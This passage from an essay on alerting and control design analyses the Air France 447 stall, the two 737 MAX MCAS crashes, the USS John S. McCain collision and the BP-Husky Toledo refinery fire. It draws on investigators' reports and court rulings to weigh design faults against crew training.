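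Before the fault, the flight director bars on flight 447 were set to hold the cruising altitude. When they returned at 2:10:26, they were set to hold a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. Only a small mode label on the display showed the change. The BEA also thought that bars become more credible when they disappear and reappear, since a pilot may assume that they return only when they are right.

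The flight director bars were displayed for 49 of the 54 seconds of the first continuous stall warning, and they indicated a nose-up attitude of about 12.5 degrees. The stall procedure for take-off uses the same figure, which could have made it seem familiar. The aircraft's pitch stayed close to the pitch bar during this time, so the BEA considered it likely that the pilot flying was trying to follow the bar. The match does not prove that he was following it, and the recorders could not show where he was looking.

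The pilot flying began pulling up at 2:10:05, while the flight director bars still showed level flight, and continued after they vanished, so the bars do not explain the original climb. The crew never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which includes switching the flight director off.

### A warning that sounded for 54 seconds

Nobody responded correctly to the stall warning even before it cut off. The BEA suggests that earlier short bursts had made the warning less believable, and that the pilot flying was worried about flying too fast. He may also have believed that an A330 cannot stall, which is true in normal law. The warning was mainly a sound, but A330 pilots work largely from visual displays. The BEA cites research finding that people under heavy workload can fail to register an alarm that conflicts with what they see. No instrument directly showed the angle of attack.

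Other A330 and A340 crews had reacted similarly. The BEA compared seventeen earlier incidents in which speed readings failed in similar conditions. Pilots noticed the stall warning, but many thought it was inconsistent with the situation, and they rarely used the unreliable airspeed procedure. This pattern is better evidence against the interface than one accident would be. But none of those incidents ended in a crash, so the alerts alone were not enough to cause one. Flight 447 crashed because there were also large and sustained nose-up inputs.

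The aircraft's message screen also gave little help. The electronic centralised aircraft monitor, or ECAM, lists faults and suggested actions on seven lines. The flight control computers had rejected the speed measurements, but the screen did not show this. It listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, and new messages rapidly displaced old ones. The pilots needed to know the cause but saw a list of effects, much as operators at Three Mile Island had a light that showed a command when they needed to know the state of a valve. Reading the list, as the pilots had been trained to do, took time and attention away from flying.

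Training had prepared the crew poorly in other ways too. The co-pilots had practised stalls in simulators only at low altitude, where they expected the warning and knew the response in advance. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed, but it presented a simple disagreement between readings, without the burst of alarms that came with the real fault. FLYING's *The Final Chapter* attributed the accident mainly to crew training and expectations. The BEA's account supports much of this, but the BEA also criticised the warning itself. In alternate law, moderate turbulence in cruise can easily set off brief stall warnings that need no urgent response. The BEA thought these were likely to reduce crews' trust in a warning they almost never meet in training or in flight.

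### What the French courts decided

The courts disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France had caused the deaths. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, another panel revived it in 2021, and a criminal court acquitted both companies in April 2023. It found some imprudent errors but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

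The Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults behind the verdict, one of which concerned the cockpit display. The judges held that Airbus should have provided a general ECAM message within the first seconds of the failure, explaining its origin. They considered that this would have let the crew react properly, and that Airbus should have acted after the first incidents in which all three probes failed. They also faulted Airbus for not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident, underrating the danger of probe failures and informing airlines too slowly. They faulted Air France over training and its handling of earlier incident reports. The list does not include the stall warning's cut-off or the returning flight director bars.

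The judges called the effect of each fault indirect but certain. That certainty is a legal conclusion, and no experiment had tested whether pilots who received such a message would have recovered. The claim is still plausible, because the correct procedure already existed and the crew failed to connect the symptoms with it. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and pointed out that prosecutors at both trials had taken the opposite view from the appeal court. Air France also said it would appeal, and Newsday (2026) reported that the case could go on for years.

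The court thought that rating the danger "major" had understated it. The next level up, "hazardous", would have led to grounding the aircraft. Such ratings depend partly on what the manufacturer expects pilots to do. The BEA found that Airbus, Air France and the regulators had thought the risk was under control because a procedure for lost airspeed existed, although crews repeatedly failed to use it. Boeing also gave a "major" rating to the failure that later brought down two 737 MAX aircraft.

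### One bad sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable tail surface that pilots use to "trim" the aircraft so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the controls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, describes how the original version worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (ASR-19-01, 2019).

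MCAS trimmed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. A high reading from one of the two sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later.

On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one from the start. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated as the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta. The computers also use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude measurements, so the left-hand values fell below those on the right. The differences triggered two more alerts, IAS DISAGREE for airspeed and ALT DISAGREE for altitude.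 The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. Both questions made sense if the instruments were the problem, but they would not have drawn his attention to the trim.

Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times over the last six minutes of the flight, until the crew no longer fully reversed each movement and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

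Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The same group of alerts followed. After MCAS activated a second time, the pilots discussed and used the two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The flight recorder shows brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had turned the switches back on. MCAS moved the nose down again five seconds later, and the crash killed 157 people.

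### Why the "AOA DISAGREE" alert was missing

Boeing had designed an alert, AOA DISAGREE, for this kind of sensor fault. It should appear when the left and right angle-of-attack readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, as they did on both flights. In May 2019 Boeing explained that the display software made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Most airlines had not bought the gauge, so the alert could not appear on most of the fleet. Boeing's engineers found the error in 2017, a few months after deliveries began. The company judged that the error did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later software update.

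From the message, pilots would have known which sensor readings to distrust, but not that MCAS was moving the tail. It might have been more useful to mechanics. The night before the accident, a different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, and the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that adjusts control forces. The Indonesian investigators' final report listed the missing alert among the factors in the accident because the earlier crew could not report it, so mechanics lacked a clue that the sensor was miscalibrated.

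### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major, which meant that it might reduce control or increase the pilots' workload. Among the assumptions that Boeing gave the NTSB were these:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure.
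- Countering it would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce heavy forces on the column, for example by trimming.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For MCAS, Boeing also expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a "runaway stabilizer" and use the cutout switches. An ordinary runaway is continuous, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, stopped when pilots trimmed against it, and started again after a pause.

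Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer at the speed and for the time that MCAS would move it. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and could tell that the nose was dropping. But the testers did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause this movement, so pilots did not experience the stick shaker or the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts. The written safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not consider those effects either. Air France's exercise had similarly presented unreliable airspeed readings without the alarms that would accompany them.

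In service, all three MAX crews faced the alerts as well as the trim problem, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. It relied on preliminary accident reports and general research into workload, and did not run a trial comparing pilots with and without the extra alerts. The NTSB showed convincingly that Boeing's tests could not support the assumption, but it is less certain how much faster pilots would have acted with fewer alerts.

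The report made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to reassess the MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate, correct pilot response, considering every alert that might accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same of manufacturers of all other American-certified transport aircraft.
3. Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own processes.
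4. Develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures.
5. Write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and put them in order of priority.
7. Require such tools on transport aircraft.

The NTSB compared the MAX pilots' situation with that of flight 447's crew, who had also been unable to identify the right procedure from their message list. After the flight 447 accident, the BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for such cases. EASA's response was rated "partially adequate", and the record was closed by February 2019. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, his testimony to the US Senate, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) noted that Indonesia's final report repeated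 all seven NTSB recommendations and added 25 more.

### Was MCAS or the crews' training the main fault?

The alerts were arguably a secondary problem. On a 737 without MCAS, a broken sensor could still have caused a stick shaker and conflicting airspeeds, but no system would have repeatedly trimmed the nose down. The Lion Air flight on the night before the crash is close to a test of this. After MCAS had moved the trim several times, the captain turned the electric trim off, turned it on again, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. Although the stick shaker continued throughout, the crew landed safely using manual trim.

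Boeing's repair also fits this view. Before the MAX returned to service at the end of 2020, the company changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too high. This change did more to remove the hazard than any other made after the crashes, and it does not depend on a pilot reading anything correctly.

The pilots on that same earlier flight did solve the problem, which is the best evidence for blaming the crews, but they did not solve it immediately, as Boeing had assumed they would. Indonesian investigators confirmed that a third, off-duty pilot was in the cockpit helping them. They worked through three checklists, and only the one for a runaway stabilizer dealt with the trim. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither Lion Air crew had any reason to suspect a system that kept trimming after a pause.

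Ethiopian Airlines' pilots had more information than Lion Air's. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a bad angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches but did not keep them off, and they left take-off power set, so the aircraft became faster and harder to trim by hand. In its comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but maintained that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered. A clearer alert might have led the pilots to use the switches sooner, before the second MCAS movement, but it would not have helped them trim by hand.

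On this evidence, MCAS was the main fault in both 737 MAX crashes, and the alerts made it harder for the pilots to recognize. Training mattered too, most clearly in the Ethiopian Airlines crash. But Boeing's safety case depended on pilots stopping a dangerous movement quickly, so the company needed to know what else those pilots would see and feel at that moment.

### The alerting rule, and the exception for the 737

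American certification rules already covered this in 14 CFR 25.1322, which requires alerts to give pilots the information they need to identify a problem and decide what to do about it. Alerts must also be easy to detect and understand in all foreseeable conditions, including when several occur at once. The rule sorts them by urgency. A warning requires an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps a later response. Designers must also limit the effects of false and nuisance alerts and provide a way to silence a faulty one that interferes with flying.

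The FAA excused the MAX from parts of this rule. It had first certified the 737 in 1967, and a new version of an old aircraft can follow older standards if meeting the current ones would be impractical or add little to safety. The MAX therefore kept the older cockpit arrangement of separate lights and messages, while newer airliners have a central screen that ranks faults.

After the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act barred the FAA from certifying a new transport aircraft unless its alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots decide which problem to deal with first. Manufacturers that had already applied for certification had two years to finish under the old rules. Boeing missed that deadline for two more versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10.

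Congress amended the law in December 2022 so that the FAA could still certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10 without a modern alerting system. One argument was that pilots who move between versions of the 737 benefit from having the same cockpit in each. In return, the amendment required two improvements across the MAX fleet. One is a "synthetic" angle of attack, calculated from other measurements, which gives the computers a third value to compare with the two sensors' readings. The other is a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

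New MAX aircraft must have both features from one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and airlines have three years from certification to fit them to existing aircraft. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the end of 2025, so the deadline for existing aircraft cannot fall before 2029. In late 2026, eight years after the Lion Air crash, airlines can still legally fly a MAX without either feature.

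A full modern alerting system might not have been enough, because the A330 had a central screen that ranked faults and the crew of flight 447 still could not find the cause. A switch that silences the stall warning would have helped both MAX crews, but the pilots of flight 447 might have used it to silence a correct one. The switch is therefore safer when paired with the synthetic angle of attack, which gives pilots independent evidence to check before they turn a warning off.

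## USS John S. McCain: steering and throttle on a touchscreen

Just before 5:24 a.m. on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned left across the bow of the Alnic MC, a tanker it was overtaking in the Singapore Strait. The tanker tore a hole in the destroyer's side, and ten sailors died in a sleeping compartment that probably flooded in less than a minute. The destroyer's rudders and engines were working normally. Its crew had misunderstood which of them was steering, a different mistake from those at Three Mile Island and on flight 447, where operators misunderstood what the machine was doing.

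Three bodies investigated the collision. The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* came out first, in late 2017. The volume also covers an unrelated collision two months earlier between the USS Fitzgerald and another ship off Japan. Singapore's investigators published their report in 2018, and the NTSB, which investigates marine as well as aviation accidents, published its own in 2019.

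### How the crew passed control between stations

The Navy put a touchscreen steering and propulsion system into service on the McCain in 2016. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, lists five stations from which sailors could steer. The two that matter most are the helm and the lee helm, neighbouring seats at one console on the bridge. A third, aft steering, is mainly for emergencies. The helmsman normally handled both steering and speed, but in difficult waters a second sailor at the lee helm took over the speed so that the helmsman could concentrate on steering.

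The ship has two propeller shafts, and the crew had to transfer them one at a time. A forum thread, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), quotes the NTSB's description of the normal procedure:

1. The sailor giving up control chooses a shaft in an on-screen menu, selects the station that will receive it and confirms.
2. An indicator blinks on both stations' screens.
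3. The sailor at the receiving station accepts and confirms, and the blinking stops.
4. Both sailors repeat the procedure for the other shaft.

The two throttles could be "ganged", or linked, so that moving one changed the speed of both shafts. Unlinked throttles let the crew run the shafts at different speeds, which turns the ship. According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, transferring throttle control between stations unlinked the throttles automatically, and the sailor who received control had to link them again.

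The rules for transferring steering depended on the mode. In the computer-assisted mode the crew mostly used, the helmsman had to agree before another station could take the steering. At 4:36 that morning the captain had ordered "backup manual", which uses analogue circuits instead of the steering computer. In this mode any station could take the steering without that agreement. That makes sense in an emergency, because a sailor at a damaged station may be unable to answer a request, but it also removed the need for the helmsman's agreement during routine steering.

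### From a change of seats to a collision

At about 5:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while adjusting the throttles, and ordered the crew to split the two jobs. Professional Mariner reports that the helmsman had been about to go to breakfast. He moved to the lee helm instead, and another sailor took the helm. The sailors were therefore settling into new jobs while they transferred the controls. The table follows the Navy's timeline and gives the ordered shaft speeds in revolutions per minute.

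| Time | Who had steering | Port (left) shaft | Starboard (right) shaft | Ship's course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm | Helm, 87 | Helm, 87 | About 230° |
| 5:20:47 | Lee helm | Lee helm, 87 | Helm, 87 | 229° by 5:21 |
| 5:22:07 | Lee helm | Lee helm, 44 | Lee helm, 87 | 216° |
| 5:23:01 | Aft steering | Lee helm, slowing | Lee helm, 87 | 194° |
| 5:23:24 | Helm | Lee helm, matched | Lee helm, matched | 183° |
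| 5:23:27 | Aft steering | Lee helm, matched | Lee helm, matched | 177° by 5:23:44 |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker hits the ship | | | |

The first mistake was the transfer of steering at 5:20:39. The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm probably took the steering by accident while transferring thrust, according to the 27 findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The screens showed which station was steering, but ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, which used a 3D replica of the console built from manuals and photographs, found that this was easy to miss. Because the ship was in backup manual mode, the helmsman did not have to approve the transfer.

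The helmsman already had a physical wheel, but turning it no longer moved the rudder. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the wheel showed only what had been commanded. A wheel permanently connected to the rudder would have prevented the mistake, and the position of a mechanical changeover switch would at least have shown which seat had control.

The transfer to the lee helm also returned the rudder to the centre. The helmsman had been holding it a few degrees to the right to counter a current, so the ship began to drift left. Control engineers try to avoid such jumps with "bumpless transfer", in which the new station starts from the old one's setting. If the lee helm had kept the few degrees of right rudder, the ship would have held its course better while the crew worked out what had happened.

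About twenty seconds later the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. An unresponsive wheel feels the same whether the steering has failed or another station has taken control, so it was as ambiguous as flight 447's silent stall warning. According to the Navy, nobody on the bridge questioned the report. The crew treated the problem as a breakdown, switching to the standby steering units and sending sailors to aft steering, where the first arrived at 5:21:55. During that time, the station next to the helmsman had control of the steering. *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a Naval Safety Command training sheet for sailors, later described this as confusion about "who had control of what".

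The lee helmsman received control of the second shaft at 5:22:04, and a second later the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The lee helmsman moved a slider on his screen, but the transfer had unlinked the throttles, so only the port shaft slowed. The starboard propeller then pushed harder than the port one and swung the bow to the left.

At 5:22:45 the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, noticed that the ship was not slowing as quickly as expected. The captain responded by ordering 5 knots. The lee helmsman slowed the port shaft further, to 32 revolutions, but the starboard shaft stayed at 87, which widened the mismatch between them. The lee helmsman matched the throttles 77 seconds after the first reduction according to the Navy's timeline, or 68 seconds according to the text of its report.

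Physical levers would have helped much more with the throttles than with the steering. A sailor can see a mismatch between two side-by-side levers at a glance, and can feel it with a hand on both. *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* (Schogol, 2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the touchscreen "deprived the lee helmsman of tactile feedback". Nobody was monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders, and a passing officer can check a pair of levers much more easily than a slider on the helmsman's screen.

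The ship had been turning at about 0.2 degrees a second before the shafts were mismatched. At that rate it would have turned about 15 degrees over the next 77 seconds, but it turned about 33. This suggests that the throttles caused about half of the turn, though the estimate is rough because steering control was also transferred during that time.

According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, a sailor in aft steering then tested the steering by turning the rudder 33 degrees to the left and did not centre it before changing modes. The NTSB found that this delayed the bridge team's attempt to turn away. The Navy counted five changes of steering station in less than three minutes.

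### How the Navy and the NTSB explained the collision

The Navy's report attributes the collision mostly to human error. It lists three causes: mistakes in operating the controls, which left the crew confused in heavy traffic; failure to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions; and poor knowledge of the steering and propulsion systems. Several sailors who handled the steering were on loan from the USS Antietam, a cruiser with significantly different controls. Even the senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles. The report explains that any station could take over steering in backup manual mode, but it contains no criticism of the design.

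The Navy was much harder on the captain. The ship entered the busy channel at 5:20, but he had planned to wait until 6:00 to bring in the Sea and Anchor Detail, a larger team with specialist helmsmen. The navigator, the operations officer and the executive officer had all recommended bringing the team in sooner. The Navy concluded that a collision would have been unlikely if he had followed their advice.

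The NTSB also held the Navy responsible, but looked further up the chain of command. Its report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It lists backup manual mode as a contributing factor. Separately, the NTSB found that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely. It also found fatigue, especially in the lee helmsman, which is not among the Navy's findings. A contributor to the forum thread wrote that the captain had put off splitting steering and speed control until the ship was in heavy traffic, reportedly to let the crew rest. If so, the delay was a trade-off between two risks rather than simply carelessness.

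News coverage made the two investigations look further apart than they were. Riviera's headline, *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, goes well beyond the NTSB's conclusion. In Panbo's *U.S. Navy destroyers without physical throttles?*, a marine electronics writer makes the opposite mistake, arguing that touchscreen throttles were not a major factor. The throttles made the ship's turn much sharper, though they did not start it.

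The best argument for blaming training is that the console had a button marked for emergency override to manual. The NTSB found that pressing it would have given the crew back their steering and probably prevented the collision. A short drill could have taught them to press it, so ProPublica's journalists were too pessimistic when they wondered whether any amount of training could have been adequate for such a console.

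But the sailors were poorly trained partly because the Navy had put a complicated system on the ship without adequate instructions. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. ProPublica found that the technical manual never mentioned the button for linking the throttles and did not fully explain how to split steering and thrust in backup manual mode.

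The system had run for years without a major accident, as gCaptain noted in republishing ProPublica's investigation. This is another argument in the design's favour, but it does not show that sailors rarely lost track of the steering. In open water, a crew that does so for three minutes drifts off course and corrects it, and the mistake may never reach an accident report.

Singapore's investigators put another mariner in a simulator in the role of the tanker's captain. Like the real captain, he slowed down instead of turning, but he ordered full astern, while the real captain had gone only to half ahead. A similar test of the McCain's console, with some crews using the touchscreen and others using levers, would be the best way to measure how much the design mattered. Neither the Navy's report nor the NTSB's findings include such a test.

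Without that test, the sequence of events is the best evidence, and it points to a bad design. A routine order led to two serious control errors within ninety seconds, and a bridge full of officers noticed neither in time. But a well-trained crew could still have recovered from the first error in seconds, and a captain who split the duties before reaching heavy traffic would have given even this crew time to recover. The crew also could have warned the tanker by radio or with the ship's whistle before the collision, but did not.

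### The return to physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would install physical throttles on every destroyer of the McCain's class that had the touchscreen controls. Before the 2017 collisions, it had been planning to replace physical throttles with touchscreens. *USNI News' Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls (2019)* reports that physical throttles were probably the most common request when the Navy surveyed its crews. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, called the touchscreen helm "overly complex". He said that shipbuilders had a lot of say in bridge design because no Navy specification covered it. According to Riviera, the NTSB had recommended that the Navy follow ASTM F1166, a general standard for designing marine equipment around its users, when modernising complex controls.

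A survey shows which controls sailors prefer, not which lead to fewer errors. The Navy's engineering reasons for the levers are stronger. Its spokeswoman, Colleen O'Rourke, told Schogol that the position of the levers would let anyone on the bridge see a mismatch immediately. This works only if the levers' own station controls the engines or motors move the levers to match orders from elsewhere. The levers would also have a lock that joins them mechanically. The lock is the better safeguard because, while it is engaged, a sailor cannot accidentally slow only one shaft, even if no one is watching.

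The Navy planned to add the levers and keep the touchscreen. It planned to fit the first set to the USS Ramage in summer 2020, and chose DDG-128 as the first new destroyer to have them. These plans date from 2019 and do not show how many destroyers have levers in late 2026.

Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, the Navy's chief engineer, also wanted information such as the ship's heading to appear in the same place on every screen, to help sailors who move between ships of the same class. This change would not have helped the sailors on loan from the Antietam, which belonged to a different class.

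New throttles also do not prevent accidental transfers of steering like the one that started the turn. The NTSB found that backup manual mode had made this transfer possible, so crews could guard against another by using that mode only in emergencies. This rule would cost far less than new hardware, but crews would have to remember it. A software change that required the helmsman's consent to any transfer outside a declared emergency would protect them even if they forgot.

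## The BP-Husky Toledo refinery: 3,712 alarms in twelve hours

On 20 September 2022 a vapour cloud caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The fire killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, who had been draining naphtha, a flammable liquid, from an overflowing drum. The control room had received 3,712 alarms in about twelve hours. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for the pipe carrying the naphtha, but nobody closed the supply valve until 18 minutes after the fire began.

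The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines. Its *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) identifies the release of naphtha onto the ground as the cause and lists five contributing factors: an alarm system that flooded operators with alarms, weak safeguards against overflow, failure to shut down in time, poor policies for abnormal situations, and failure to learn from earlier incidents.

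### How liquid reached a drum meant for gas

A refinery heats crude oil in a tall tower to separate it into products. Naphtha, the lightest of these, leaves the top as vapour, condenses and collects in a vessel called the overhead accumulator. At Toledo, some of the naphtha went to the hydrotreater for further processing, and some went to the Coker Gas Plant, where it washed sulphur compounds out of gas inside an absorber tower. The cleaned gas flowed to the fuel gas mix drum, which blended gas from around the refinery and fed it to furnaces and boilers. When liquid got into the drum, it was usually a non-flammable mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas, and workers drained it by hand.

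The naphtha reached the drum through a chain of events that took almost a day:

1. On the evening of 19 September, water built up in the accumulator. A new gauge read 69% at the point where water began to spill into the naphtha outlet, whereas the old gauge had read 100%. Nobody had told the operators about the difference.
2. The water upset equipment downstream, and a relief valve began to open and close violently. At 8:12 the next morning the vibration broke off a small drain pipe. Operators shut down the hydrotreater and bypassed the gas plant.
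3. The bypass was incomplete. Operators closed the naphtha valve to the absorber tower but left the gas lines open, so a path remained from the tower to the mix drum.
4. Naphtha could now leave the accumulator only for storage. At 4:56 p.m. a board operator tried to reduce it by cutting off the light crude oil. The sudden change heated the crude tower and sent a surge of vapour to the top. The accumulator rose from 47% to 89% full within about five minutes.
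5. The board operators feared that liquid would reach a compressor and shut down another unit. At 5:41 they opened the naphtha valve to the bypassed gas plant, intending to store the excess there.

The day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the absorber tower, and the night shift did not know. The tower filled up to the gas line, and naphtha ran through the bypass into the mix drum.

| Time (p.m.) | In the plant | In the control room |
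|---|---|---|
| 5:53 | The absorber tower is filling | Two high-level alarms sound for the tower |
| 6:06 | The tower is about to overflow | An operator temporarily hides both alarms |
| 6:10 | Naphtha is entering the mix drum | The drum's first high-level alarms sound |
| 6:15 | The drum's level passes the top of the measured range | A "high-high" alarm sounds |
| 6:16 or 6:17 | Outside operators check the drum and start draining | A board operator radios them |
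| 6:20 | Naphtha reaches a furnace, which gives off black smoke | |
| 6:27 | | The refinery coordinator orders a shutdown |
| 6:32 | The brothers open small valves onto the ground | One level reading drops to zero |
| 6:38 | They open a larger valve | |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites | |
| 6:55 | The measured flow of naphtha to the gas plant falls to zero | |
| 7:04 | | An operator closes the valve opened at 5:41 |

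A board operator told the outside crew to "just drain it as fast as you guys can". The safe route, a pipe to the flare system, could carry about 9,800 barrels a day, but more than 18,700 barrels a day were flowing towards the drum. A second drain, to the sewer, could carry about 15,600 more. Even both together may not have been enough, because the supply valve could pass an estimated 30,000 barrels a day and the flow was too high for its meter to measure.

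The outside crew did not know that the board operators had opened that valve. Several of them believed they were draining amine and water, and the CSB thinks the brothers may have believed it too. They wore breathing apparatus in case the liquid gave off hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas. The refinery had no procedure for a high level in this drum.

### Two seconds per alarm

At the usual limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has an average of 60 seconds for each one. The figures for Toledo, from the CSB's counts, are far lower:

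| Period | Alarms | Average time per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m. | 3,712 | 11.6 s |
| 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 765 | 5.9 s |
| 6:10 to 6:17 p.m., from the drum's first alarm to the radio call | 55 | about 9 s |
| Busiest ten minutes of the night shift | 281 | 2.1 s |

Two people were sharing a console that normally had one operator, so each had twice as much time per alarm if they split the alarms evenly. One had worked alone in the control room for less than a month, and the other had six years' experience. One of the two recalled feeling "very overwhelmed" as alarms kept coming in.

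The six or seven minutes before the radio call, though apparently the clearest harm from the alarm flood, may not have mattered much. If the operator had called at 6:10, the outside crew would have started draining sooner but still might not have kept up. To stop the overflow, someone had to connect the rising level in the drum with the valve that the board operators had opened half an hour earlier. An alarm flood makes that reasoning difficult because each new alarm interrupts it.

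### Why colour-coded priority did not help

The mix drum's high-level alarm was already marked in the colour for high priority. Colour helps operators choose from a list of alarms if they have time to look at the list and few other alarms share the colour. During the flood, a new alarm arrived every few seconds. Priority colours are still better than identical alerts for different dangers, but they only rank alarms, without showing what caused them.

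The operators eventually noticed this alarm and responded in their usual way, which worked on most days. One told investigators that when he saw a high level he would radio the outside crew, and then "you'll see the level go away". In Endsley's terms, the operators had perceived the high level without comprehending where the liquid came from, and they could not have learned this from a brighter colour.

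A different alarm might have shown the operators where the naphtha was going, because its label, "High Flow from Coker Gas Plant to Fuel Gas Mix Drum", named both ends of the route. It was the most frequent alarm between 5:30 and 6:45, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The operators may have mistaken their best clue for an instrument fault because the alarm repeated so often.

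### What the displays left out

Early that afternoon, the meter on the pipe from the accumulator to storage reached the top of its range, 10,000 barrels a day, and stayed there for most of two hours. It showed a steady number, although the true flow could have been anything above that. The control valve was fully open, so the operators had lost their only means of controlling the accumulator's level. A message that the flow was out of range would have been more useful than the number.

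The console also had no overview of the material balance, which compares what flows into a vessel with what flows out. If more goes in than comes out, the vessel is filling, whatever its level gauge reads. At 5:45 at least 13 barrels of naphtha a minute were flowing towards the absorber tower, and none could leave through the closed outlet at the bottom. Showing those two numbers side by side could have helped the operators see where the liquid was collecting. Such a display needs accurate meters, though, and a balance for the accumulator would have been wrong that afternoon because its outflow meter was stuck at 10,000.

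BP had met this problem before, at its Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed into a second vessel and then into the open air, where the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The operators had no display that adequately compared flows in and out, and the tower's level gauge was calibrated for a liquid of the wrong density. After the accident, the CSB recommended a balance display, but it addressed the recommendation to the Texas City refinery, which could comply without any change to the screens at Toledo.

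Toledo's mix drum had a density problem too. One of its two level gauges measured the pressure of the liquid and converted it to a height, assuming a density close to that of water (0.998). The naphtha's density was about 0.67, so when the liquid filled the whole measured range, the gauge read:

0.67 ÷ 0.998 = 67%

The gauge therefore never set off its own high-high alarm. The second gauge used radar to find the surface and correctly read full. An operator who noticed the disagreement and knew what it meant could have inferred that the liquid was much lighter than water, and so probably not the amine mixture the crew expected. The same two gauges had disagreed in the same way during an overflow in 2019.

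At 6:32 the brothers opened a valve on the pressure gauge, and the gauge's reading fell to zero. Three minutes later a board operator radioed that the liquid level in the drum might have dropped, but the drum was still full. An outside operator corrected him after looking at the drum's sight glass, a window that shows the liquid inside.

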